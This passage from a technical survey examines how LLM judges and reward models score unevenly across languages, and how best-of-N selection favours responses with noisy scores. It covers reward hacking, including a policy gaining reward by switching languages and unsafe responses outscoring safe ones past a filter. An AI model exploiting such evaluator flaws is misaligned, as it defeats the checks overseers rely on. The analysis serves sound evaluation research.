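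Three of those eight judged outputs in low-resource languages. One used only GPT-4o to judge Nepali, another scored Yorùbá answers with three commercial models, and the third treated a judge's preferences in 18 languages as correct labels. The figure of 23 is also generous, because a check in just one language was enough to be counted. For example, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

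Of the eight papers in which low-resource languages made up at least half of the coverage, six dealt mainly with South Asia. Watts and colleagues (2024) compared judges with people in ten Indian languages, nine of which the review classes as low-resource. Agreement dropped when judges scored single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia, and it was lower for answers that depended on cultural detail. Hada and colleagues (2024) studied nine languages and found that GPT-4 leaned toward high scores where people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet. Inflated scores for single answers could explain part of the drop that Watts and colleagues saw, but so could culture and ordinary error.

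### Accuracy outside English

One way to test a judge without human labels is to damage a good response and check whether the judge prefers the original. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) did this with edits such as cutting or shuffling sentences, changing numbers and adding repetition. The judge, a compressed Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, was given each pair in both orders.

| Language | Original preferred | Same verdict after swapping the order |
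|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% |

In Swahili, the judge changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs when the responses swapped places. The original's win rate differed by only eight points between the two orders, so most of the changes cancelled out, as noise would. A fixed preference for one position therefore doesn't explain them.

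The test has only ten original responses per language, and their content differs across the four languages. The edits also aren't equally damaging in each language. For example, one edit removes capitalised words and similar tokens, but Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters. The Swahili result is large enough to take seriously, but the ordering of the other three languages is not reliable.

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 22 judges, all models that read images as well as text. They translated pairs of answers to questions about images into 24 languages and measured how often each judge picked the better answer. The table shows results for four of the judges.

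| Judge | Average, 25 languages | English | Hindi | Bengali | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 81.7% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 78.6% | 76.7% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8% | 69.6% | 68.2% | 66.4% | 62.0% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 58.8% | 62.0% | 57.8% | 57.7% | 53.3% |

Each language has about 1,240 pairs, so differences of about a point mean little. GPT-5 therefore performs almost equally well across languages. Most judges did worst in Kazakh, which Laskar and colleagues added because their list had so few low-resource languages. Tests that include Hindi, Arabic and Greek but no lower-resource languages will tend to understate how much reliability differs between languages.

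GPT-5 was the best judge, and its accuracy depended much more on the type of question than on the language. It picked the better answer on 88% of mathematical questions but only 61% of general instructions, a gap of 27 points, while its best and worst languages differed by about two points. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on translated comparisons raised its accuracy across languages by ten points over its best prompted result, although some of that gain probably came from learning the task rather than the languages.

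### A threshold that moves with the language

All the accuracy figures above for pairs of answers come from comparisons within one language. Developers also use scores one at a time, for example to block any response whose safety score falls below a fixed value. To see why a judge can pass the first test and fail at the second job, split its error in language ℓ into a constant bias b_ℓ and a remainder ε that averages zero:

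s(x, y) = r(x, y) + b_ℓ + ε(x, y)

When two responses to a prompt are in the same language, the bias drops out of the difference between their scores:

s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + ε(x, y₁) − ε(x, y₂)

The language bias b_ℓ does not cancel when a filter compares a single score with a fixed threshold T. The filter accepts a response if r + b_ℓ + ε > T, which is the same as r + ε > T − b_ℓ, so a language with a positive bias effectively has a lower threshold.

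The invented figures below compare a shift in level with an increase in noise. A better response is worth 0.5, a worse one is worth −0.5, and the threshold is 0. The remaining errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Language | Bias | Spread of errors | Pair ranked correctly | Better response accepted | Worse response accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 92% | 84% | 16% |
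| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 92% | 98% | 50% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 64% | 60% | 40% |

Pairwise test results are the same for languages A and B, but the filter accepts three times as many bad responses in B. In language C, the overall acceptance rate is 50%, the same as in A, but responses are ranked less accurately. Setting a separate threshold for each language would fully correct the filtering problem in B but would not improve the rankings in C.

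*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how evaluators scored the same responses in different languages, with higher scores tending to go to languages that are less common on the web. It tested four judges and four reward models in 23 languages, using translations it describes as professional and checked by people. The judges' average score on a five-point scale ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. The reward models' average score was lowest in English and highest in Greek, and it had a rank correlation of −0.81 with a language's share of web pages.

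They then set one threshold for each reward model and task category, at the median score, and applied it to every language. The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates reached 43 points, and 34 points even where pairwise accuracy was above 95%. *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, an earlier poster on the work by Zhou, Resck and colleagues, reports a standard deviation of 8.4 points in this high-accuracy group.

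One example is the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" In both English and Ukrainian, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B correctly scored an answer that challenged the premise higher than one that accepted it. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English, where the filter blocked it, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, where it passed. On safety prompts overall, this model accepted 23% of responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian.

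The Bradley-Terry loss ignores the absolute level of scores, so it does not constrain the shift b_ℓ when the responses to each prompt share a language. This can't fully explain the shifts, because prompted judges with a written five-point scale show the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models score more leniently when they are uncertain what good text looks like. Languages whose text was harder for the models to predict did get higher reward scores. Within a single language, however, harder-to-predict text often got lower scores, and language still predicted the score after controlling for prediction difficulty.

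A constant shift in scores for a language does not affect best-of-N selection if all the candidates are in that language. It can affect selection if a policy can answer in a different language from the prompt, or mix two, because the candidates' scores may then shift by different amounts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) treats comparisons between answers in different languages separately from comparisons within one language. Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to gain reward by switching languages, but they did not train one to test this.

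### What is left after correcting the level

Subtracting each language's average offset reduced the mean gap in acceptance rates from 33.4 points to 11.6. Some of the remaining gap is probably sampling error, since each language had only about 100 responses per category. But Zhou and colleagues also found differences that subtracting a constant cannot remove. After they centred the scores, 18.8% of the variance came from particular responses scoring unusually high or low in particular languages. Most of this variance should be error, because the content is the same in each language. The standard deviation of this component is about 43% of that of the centred scores, and it is the closest the study comes to measuring noise between languages directly.

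The pairwise results also point to uneven noise, although Zhou and colleagues call them stable. Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked 99% of English chat pairs correctly but only 83% of Hindi pairs and 74% of Hebrew ones. A uniform shift in a language's scores cannot cause these gaps, so either the errors are larger in Hebrew or the model's scores respond less to real differences in quality. The second explanation has some support, because centred scores were most spread out in English (standard deviation 5.92) and least in Persian (4.69). A wider spread of scores may mean that the model tells responses apart better, not that its errors are larger.

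Per-language thresholds also need a reliable way to identify the language. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi safety prompts in English text, and a standard detector labeled 44% of the wrapped prompts as English. The English threshold was lower, and applying it raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%.

### Using the disagreement

If a judge's errors fall on different items in different languages, asking it the same question in several languages should improve its accuracy. Fu and Lu (2026) tested this in *When Languages Disagree* with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The model judged whether answers were right, and half of them were wrong. It translated each item itself and judged each version separately, and the majority verdict was taken as final. The table shows its accuracy on five of the six test sets.

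| Test set | One language | Vote across languages | Reflection in one language | Reflection across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Pronouns (Wino-X) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Reading (Belebele) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-ProX) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

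Voting helped slightly on three of these sets and fell to the level of guessing on the other two. Fu and Lu say the verdicts were too noisy to combine by a simple count, but noise alone would not explain the drop. Five independent verdicts, each with a 58.6% chance of being right, would produce a correct majority about 66% of the time. For a vote to be less accurate than the individual verdicts, the verdicts must be wrong together on many items. For example, if a judge is right in all five languages on 40% of items and in two of the five on the rest, its average accuracy is 64%, but the vote is right only 40% of the time.

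The translations may have made the results worse. The pronoun test depends on an ambiguous word such as "it", and a translation into a language with grammatical gender can settle the ambiguity, sometimes wrongly. The cause-and-effect test includes Quechua and Haitian Creole, which a model of this size probably translates badly.

Fu and Lu's method, in the last column, shows the judge its conflicting verdicts and its reasons for each, then asks it to decide again. It repeats this up to three times or until the versions mostly agree. This lets a minority verdict with a good reason win. The fair baseline is reflection in one language, which the method beats by 0.4 to 4.2 points. The method also raised GPT-4.1's score on the cause-and-effect test from 82.8% to 85.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 85.5% to 88.6%. With more than three rounds, the judge became more consistent across languages but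 less accurate.

Another piece of their evidence is weaker because it counts an item as solved if the judge is right in at least one language. Verdicts are yes or no, so four coin flips would solve 94% of items under this rule. The share of solved items rises faster when they add languages than when they sample repeatedly in one language. This shows that verdicts vary more between languages than between repeated calls, but not that the extra languages contribute knowledge.

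### Whether the translations are to blame

Most of these studies rely on translated text, and a bad translation can change which answer is better. It may obscure the mistake that made one answer worse, or add a mistake to the better answer. The judge would then be right to change its verdict, but the study would count the change as unreliability.

Laskar and colleagues tested the effect of translation quality by repeating part of their work with weaker translators. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 68.8% with the best translator to 64.4% and then 58.1% with weaker ones. This 10.7-point drop is larger than the judge's 7.6-point gap between English and Kazakh. The ranking of the judges stayed the same, which Laskar and colleagues take as a sign that their findings about languages are real. The stable order supports their ranking of judges, but it is weak evidence about the gaps between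 languages, since even a good translator may be worse at Kazakh than at French.

GPT-5's results answer the objection better. It judged the same Kazakh translations and lost only 1.1 points relative to English, so the translations must have kept most of the information needed to choose correctly. A weaker judge's larger loss therefore comes mainly from the judge itself, though clumsy wording that GPT-5 can handle may explain part of it.

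The objection is weaker against the shift in score level, because poor translation should lower a response's score, and Zhou and colleagues found higher scores in lower-resource languages. Judges might instead favour the style of translated text, a bias that *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) sets out to reduce. That bias could help explain why the reward models scored English, the only untranslated text, so low, but it would not by itself explain why Hindi translations outscored Italian ones.

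KC's test avoids translation by taking responses from a corpus in each language, so the content it compares differs between languages. A cleaner design would have native speakers write and label comparable material in each language, but this is expensive, and most expensive in the languages where reliability is most in doubt.

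## Why does picking the highest score favour the noisiest inputs?

An evaluator whose errors average zero over all responses still tends to overrate the response it scores highest. A response can score highest because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it, and usually both contribute. Larger errors can raise a score further, so a disproportionate number of the top-scoring responses come from regions where the evaluator is noisy.

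### Disappointment without bias

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed a general result in decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options of uncertain value. If every option's estimated value is unbiased and a decision-maker picks the highest estimate, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. Suppose three options are equally good, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the three errors averages 0.85, so the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average.

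The curse weakens when the options differ more in true value, because the best one is then more likely to get the highest score. With true values spaced one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. With a spacing of three units, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. A simulation error in the original paper had made the curse look much weaker, with an average disappointment of only 0.22 at a spacing of one unit.

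Economists already knew a version of this problem from auctions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, trace it to a 1971 paper on auctions for things that are worth the same to every bidder, such as an oil lease. If everyone bids their estimate, whoever overestimated the most wins, which puts accurate bidders at a disadvantage. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers a bidder with a perfect estimate against nine bidders with noisy but unbiased ones. The perfect estimate wins only if all nine rivals guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions (½ to the ninth power).

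Decision rules chosen with a statistical model have the same problem. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) surveyed 55 papers from a management journal that estimated a model from data, used it to choose a rule, and reported how much the rule would improve outcomes. Of these papers, 53 relied on a model to measure the improvement, and 35 used the same model for both choosing the rule and measuring the improvement. The researchers then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could raise expected employment. The usual method still reported gains of about 60%, similar to the 22–75% that published studies had estimated from real data. This does not show that the published gains were false, and one of the teams behind those studies has since confirmed gains with a method that does not depend on the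 model.

The exaggeration equals the model's average error over the choices the rule makes. For an evaluator, this is the average of e(x, y) over the selected responses, which can be well above zero even if the average over all responses is zero. Scoring the winner with a second model trained on separate data removes only the part of the exaggeration caused by random noise in the first model's data.

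### Two regions and sixteen candidates

In this example of uneven noise, an evaluator scores eight candidates from each of two regions, A and B, and a selector keeps the one with the highest score. True quality has mean 0 and variance 1 in both regions. The evaluator's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 in both, but their standard deviation is 0.5 in region A and 2 in region B.

Quality and error are independent, so their variances add. The standard deviation of the scores is √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12 in A and √(1 + 4) = 2.24 in B. The largest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.42, so the highest score averages 1.42 × 1.12 = 1.59 in A and 1.42 × 2.24 = 3.18 in B.

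How much of each score is real quality? Write τ² for the variance of true quality and σ² for the variance of the errors. Given a score s, the probability that the true quality is r is proportional to

exp(−r² / 2τ²) · exp(−(s − r)² / 2σ²)

The first factor measures how common quality r is, and the second how likely the evaluator is to make the error that turns r into s. The product is largest where r/τ² = (s − r)/σ². As a function of r it is a normal curve, so its peak is also its average, and solving for r gives

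expected true quality = s · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction is the signal variance divided by the total variance, which is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 in region A and 1 / 5 = 0.2 in region B. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls every score toward the average. If the average quality in a region is μ instead of 0, the formula applies to the distance from μ.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
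| Standard deviation of errors | 0.5 | 2 |
| Best of eight scores, on average | 1.59 | 3.18 |
| Signal variance / total variance | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected true quality of that candidate | 1.27 | 0.64 |
| Average error in its score | +0.3 | +2.5 |

The top candidate in B has twice the score of the top candidate in A but half the quality. The selector picks from B about 86% of the time. Its picks have an average quality of 0.84, because the few candidates from A that win tend to be very good. If the selector had ignored the eight candidates in B, the average would have been 1.27, so including them lowered the average quality by a third.

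### Ranking by shrunk scores

Multiplying each score by its region's fraction before ranking fixes this. The best shrunk scores then average 1.27 in A and 0.64 in B, and the selector picks from A about 86% of the time. Average quality rises to 1.31, slightly better than using region A alone, because a candidate from B occasionally scores high enough to be the better choice even after shrinking.

If the noise were equal everywhere, shrinkage would multiply all the scores by the same fraction, which would change the estimate of the winner's quality but not which input won. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested this use of the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. The system proposes four rewrites, scores them on a small set of questions, and keeps the best if it beats the current version. In one test with 16 questions, the winners'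 average advantage over the other rewrites was off by 5.0 percentage points before shrinkage and by at most 0.6 after it. However, estimates of the fraction from a single run were imprecise, and the formula shrank the scores too little when a few of the rewrites were disastrous, which a normal distribution does not allow for.

In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) modelled hiring and college admissions with two groups of candidates who are equally good, but where the assessor's unbiased estimates are noisier for one group. In a large pool, ranking by the raw estimates selects a larger share of the noisier group whenever there are places for fewer than half of the candidates. With the variances from the example above and equal numbers in each region, keeping the top 10% of scores would accept about 17% of region B and 3% of region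 A.

The effect reverses when more than half of the candidates pass the filter, because large errors also push candidates to the bottom of the ranking. A filter that discards the lowest 10% of scores would discard 17% of region B and 3% of region A. A developer who builds training pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt would therefore get too many responses with noisy scores in both groups.

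When there are few places, ranking by shrunk estimates selects fewer candidates from the noisier group than from the other. In the example, a response from B has to score four times as far above the average as a response from A to have the same expected quality. Emelianov and colleagues also proved that selecting the same share of each group gives better average quality than raw ranking, and nobody needs to know how large the errors are to use this rule. Similarly, with the 16 candidates, tossing a coin to choose a region and then taking its top scorer gives an average quality of about 0.95, compared with 0.84 for picking the highest raw score.

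Preferring region B would be reasonable in two situations. One is when someone will accurately check a shortlist before making the final choice. Among candidates with the same score, true quality has a standard deviation of 0.89 in B but 0.45 in A, so a candidate from B is more likely to turn out far better than expected. In their two-stage model, Emelianov and colleagues found that equal shares can reduce final quality for some shortlist sizes, though by much less than they improve it for others.

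The other is a region where true quality also varies more. If the standard deviation of true quality in B were 2 instead of 1, the fraction would be 4 / 8 = 0.5, and the top candidate in B would have an expected quality of 2.0. Favouring B would then be correct. A developer therefore needs some measure of true quality to determine how much of the spread in a region's scores is error before discounting them.

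Real reward models also depart from the formula. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives it for a reward model with the same independent noise on every response. Under that assumption, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so stricter selection can't make the result worse. The paper also tests best-of-N with pairs of reward models, treating one as the truth and the other as the evaluator. In one set of tests, the true reward hardly fell as selection became stricter, but in another it fell clearly for nearly every evaluator.

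Uneven noise can cause such a fall, although the experiment does not show that it did. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) proves that, with normally distributed scores, drawing more candidates can reduce accuracy if the scores of incorrect answers vary widely enough. An incorrect answer with a large positive error then scores higher than the correct ones.

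### Noise that depends on the prompt

In the example, the harm came from making the two regions compete. Suppose instead that region A is a question in English and region B is a question in Swahili, from two different users. The variances are the same as before, and each question has eight candidate responses. Both users need an answer, so the selector keeps one response per question, and no Swahili response can displace an English one. The English user gets an expected quality of 1.27 and the Swahili user gets 0.64.

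*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) analyses noise of this type, with a standard deviation σ_x that depends on the prompt x but is the same for every response to it. If m_N is the average of the largest of N standard normal draws, the expected gain over a random response is

gain on prompt x = m_N · τ² / √(τ² + σ_x²)

The gain shrinks as the noise grows, but it never becomes negative. Under this model, selection still helps the Swahili user, but less than it helps the English user. Shrinking the scores would not help, because it would not change the order of the responses to either question. Only a more accurate evaluator or more candidates would improve the Swahili answer.

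A perfect evaluator would gain m_N · τ, so a noisy one captures a fraction τ / √(τ² + σ_x²) of the possible gain. This fraction is also the correlation between score and true quality among responses to that prompt. It is 0.89 for the English question and 0.45 for the Swahili one.

A judge's correlation with reference scores can be much higher over many prompts at once than among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variance in its scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to a single prompt. Best-of-4 selection captured 21% of the possible gain, fairly close to the 27% that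 the formula predicts.

Some of that loss came from the scoring format. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of the comparisons between similar responses were ties. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two responses directly raised the share of the gain it captured from 21% to 61%. The set included some very easy pairs, which inflates both figures.

Prompt-level noise does distort selection when responses to different prompts compete for the same places, such as when a developer keeps the highest-scoring 10% of all prompt-response pairs as training data. The noisier prompts then supply too many of the selected pairs, as region B did. *Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models for selection across prompts, paired a fixed response with the wrong prompts and found that changing the prompt moved the score about as much as changing the response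 did.

### Noise that depends on the response

Finally, let regions A and B be short and long answers to a single question. The selector now returns a long answer 86% of the time, although long answers are no better and score no higher on average. Someone who looked only at the selected answers would conclude that the evaluator is biased toward length. Here ranking by shrunk scores does change the outcome, raising the average quality from 0.84 to 1.31.

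The general model lets the standard deviation of the error, σ(x, y), depend on the response as well as the prompt. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a spread of this form in its simulations to test whether a reward model can learn both the score and its spread. An answer's format can play the same role as its length. If an evaluator judges plain paragraphs accurately but makes large errors in both directions on answers full of tables, best-of-N will return too many answers with tables. This bias grows with the number of candidates, and reinforcement learning can increase it further by training the policy to write more such answers.

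Picking the highest score favours responses with noisy scores only if errors can raise those scores as well as lower them. The process reward models that Lee and colleagues tested score a solution by its worst step, so extra steps can lower the score but never raise it. Long solutions can therefore lose under such a model even though their scores are less reliable. A maximum score also limits how much noise can help, since an answer that deserves 9 out of 10 can gain at most one point from an error.

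The same characteristic can be a property of the prompt in one system and of the response in another. Language is a property of the prompt if a policy always replies in the user's language, but of the response if the policy sometimes answers a Swahili question in English. The scores for that question are then noisier for the Swahili replies than for the English ones, so the selector will favour the Swahili replies even when the English ones are equally good.

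## Does more search make the problem worse?

More search makes the result worse only if true quality falls over some range as the score rises. With best-of-N, drawing more candidates tends to raise the score of the chosen response. This helps as long as higher-scoring responses are better on average, but hurts once the highest scores go to bad responses. Whether that happens depends on how common extreme scoring errors are and which responses receive them.

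### Reading only the top of the ranking

Take all the responses a policy might give to one prompt and rank them by proxy score. Write u for a response's quantile, the share of responses that score below it, and Q(u) for the average true reward at that quantile. The top scorer of N candidates lies below quantile u only if all N of them do, which happens with probability u^N. This probability rises with u at the rate N·u^(N−1), so the expected true reward of the selected response is

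V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) developed this description of best-of-N in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, and *Whether or Where?* builds its analysis on it. The weight N·u^(N−1) shifts quickly toward the highest scores as N grows. The table gives the chance that the selected response comes from the top 10%, 5% or 1% of scores.

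| Candidates | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% | 4% |
| 16 | 81% | 56% | 15% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 96% | 47% |
| 256 | >99.9% | >99.9% | 92% |

With 64 candidates, the lower 95% of the ranking hardly affects the result, so a small defect at the top can matter a lot. Suppose a response's true reward equals its quantile, except that the top 1% of scores go to worthless responses. A response chosen at random then has an average true reward of 0.49. Best-of-N raises the average to 0.81 with nine or ten candidates, but it falls to 0.51 with 64 and 0.08 with 256. The defect would barely lower accuracy on a benchmark of random pairs, since 98% of those pairs contain no response from the top 1%.

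A related formula gives the value of one more candidate:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u)

Here u^N · (1 − u) is the probability that the first N candidates all fall below u and the next one lands above it. This weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the value of a 65th candidate depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 98.5th percentile. The weight is never negative, so V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. *Whether or Where?* also proves that V never has more turning points than Q.

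Khalaf and colleagues made a stronger claim, that V has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward. A change to the example shows that this is too strong. If the responses with the top 0.01% of scores have a true reward of 1, V rises to 0.81 at ten candidates, falls to about 0.05 near 460, and rises again to 0.63 by 10,000. The claim does hold when Q changes direction at most once, in which case V can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

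### How quickly extreme errors become rare

The simplest kind of noise is an error that is independent of true quality. Suppose half the responses are correct (a true reward of 1) and half are incorrect (0). A correct response with score s has an error of s − 1, and an incorrect one has an error of s. The more likely an error of s − 1 is relative to an error of s, the stronger the evidence that the response is correct. The table shows the chance that a response is correct, given its score, for three error distributions with a scale of 1.

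| Score | Gaussian (normal) | Laplace | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | >99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 73% | 51% |

If errors follow a Gaussian distribution, each extra unit of error cuts the probability by a larger factor than the one before, so very high scores are strong evidence of quality. A Laplace distribution has an exponential tail, where each extra unit cuts the probability by the same factor, so the evidence stops growing as scores rise. A Student-t distribution has a heavy tail, where an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

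*Whether or Where?* extends this to any bounded true reward R. Let λ be the limiting rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls as the error grows. As N increases, the selected response's expected true reward tends to

m(λ) = average of (R · e^(λR)) / average of e^(λR)

With Gaussian errors, λ is infinite and best-of-N keeps improving toward the best possible reward as N grows. With Laplace errors, λ is finite and performance levels off somewhere between the average and the best. With heavy-tailed errors, λ is zero and best-of-N eventually does no better than a random choice. In that case, if some finite number of candidates does better than random, there is a best N beyond which more search does harm.

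Even in the favourable case, returns diminish quickly. If errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and true rewards are spread evenly over a range, the gap between the selected candidate's true reward and the best reward shrinks roughly as σ / √(2 ln N), where N is the number of candidates. Halving the gap requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

When errors have heavy tails, the location of the peak depends mostly on the shape of the error distribution. In the half-correct example, the best N is 5 for Student-t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and about 23 with five. Tripling the size of the errors lowers the peaks but hardly changes the best N.

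Testing best-of-N with a limited number of candidates can't rule out a decline with more candidates. If even a small share of the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the true reward of the top-scoring candidate eventually falls back to the average as N grows, and making those errors rarer only delays this. A defect that affects only the top 0.01% of scores can change the expected result at 64 candidates by at most 0.64% of the range of true reward. A smooth rise up to 64 candidates is therefore little evidence of what happens at 10,000.

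Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already shown in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of selecting for higher scores depends on how heavy the tails of the error distribution are. They proved that if errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, raising the score threshold eventually leaves responses that are no better than average. If the tails are light enough and true quality has no upper limit, the quality of the selected responses grows without bound. They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger model, Starling 7B, gave 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model scores that looked approximately normally distributed. A direct search for token sequences that Starling 7B would overrate found only modestly higher scores.

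That evidence is reassuring about heavy tails, but it concerns the distribution of scores and does not show that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues themselves thought the independence assumption was probably wrong, because earlier experiments had found that optimizing against reward models lowers true quality.

### Scale beats shift

Suppose an evaluator grades good responses precisely and bad ones erratically. At each level of true reward r, let the error be normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ(r). The logarithm of the probability density of score s is then

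−s² / 2σ(r)² + s·r / σ(r)² − r² / 2σ(r)² − log σ(r) + constant

For a very high score, the term in s² outweighs the rest. It depends on r only through the spread, and its penalty is smallest where σ(r) is largest. An extreme score therefore most likely comes from the quality level with the noisiest scores. *Whether or Where?* calls this result "scale beats shift", because the scale of the errors matters more than how much quality raises the average score. If one level has the widest errors, the quality of the response chosen by best-of-N approaches that level as N grows. If that level is below average, unlimited search is worse than choosing at random, even though every error is Gaussian with mean zero.

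For example, suppose half the responses are correct and half are incorrect. An evaluator's scores average 1 for the correct responses, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0 for the incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1. This evaluator scores the correct response higher in 81% of correct–incorrect pairs.

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
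| Chance that the selected response is correct | 50% | 66% | 73% | 67% | 50% | 27% | 9% |

The correct group's higher average decides the outcome at first. With more candidates, the incorrect group's wider spread takes over, and 64 candidates are no better than one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives an estimate of where this happens, with the subscripts c and w for correct and wrong:

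N* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ]

N* is roughly the number of candidates at which the highest score among wrong candidates reaches the highest score among correct ones. Here it is e², or about 7, close to the true peak at 5.

The same study tested for this pattern in six real reward models. Each scored responses to mathematics and coding problems, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect responses often had higher variance. Because responses in these tasks are either correct or incorrect, with no partial credit, any variation in scores among the incorrect ones is error. In some settings, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N increased.

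*Whether or Where?* checked both of its predictions with simulated scores. The main set of 54 simulations combined nine error types with six levels of correlation between score and true reward, which had a standard deviation of 1. With Gaussian and Laplace errors, performance never clearly declined within 512 candidates. With the four heaviest-tailed Student-t distributions, it declined at all six correlations. A more accurate evaluator delayed and reduced the decline. For the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved peak performance from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30.

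Another 12 simulations used Gaussian errors whose spread depended on quality, differing by a factor of about seven between the best and worst responses. More search helped up to 512 candidates when the best responses had the noisiest scores. In four of the six settings where the worst responses had the noisiest scores, reward peaked at 4, 6, 12 and 32 candidates and then declined. The largest drop from a peak was 1.94. Because the best possible reward was 1.73 above average, that setting must have ended below the average reward of a random choice. The setting that peaked at 32 candidates still lost 0.60, although its evaluator ranked 83% of pairs correctly. In the other two settings, the evaluators were so accurate that any decline lay beyond 512 candidates.

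### Noise that belongs to a region

Uneven noise does less damage when it depends on the type of response, such as long answers, and is unrelated to quality. If true rewards are bounded and errors are Gaussian, the top-scoring response still almost always comes from the type with the widest errors once N is large. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves a result of this kind for two groups of responses. But within the type with the widest errors, the noise is the same for good and bad responses, so the ordinary Gaussian case applies and further search keeps finding better responses of that type.

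In the earlier example with an accurate region A and a noisy region B, if there are 1,000 candidates, half from each region, the selected response almost always comes from B. Its average quality is about 1.4, up from 0.84 with 16 candidates. Selecting only from the 500 candidates in A would have given 2.7. More search helped, but the noisy region cut the possible gain by about half.

How bad the outcome gets therefore depends on what the noisy region contains. Unlimited search can reach excellent responses if the region includes them, but if the best responses there are mediocre, the search ends with mediocre responses and passes over better ones elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues describe such a case in a footnote. True quality is normally distributed, and the error has a variance of 4 for responses with quality between −1 and 1 and is zero for the rest. They say that ever stricter selection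 leads to a quality of 0, but it works out to 1, the top of the noisy band. Responses worth 3 or 4 exist and are scored accurately, but errors push the scores of some responses in the noisy band even higher.

In the worst case, nearly everything in the noisy region is bad. Wachi and colleagues study safe and unsafe responses that have passed an imperfect safety filter. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. Best-of-N then picks an unsafe response at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500. If the filter let through a tenth as many of these responses, the search would reach the same failure rate with ten times as many candidates.

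Gaussian noise that differs only between prompts, as in the earlier example of English and Swahili questions, can't cause a decline in this way.

### Failures in code generation

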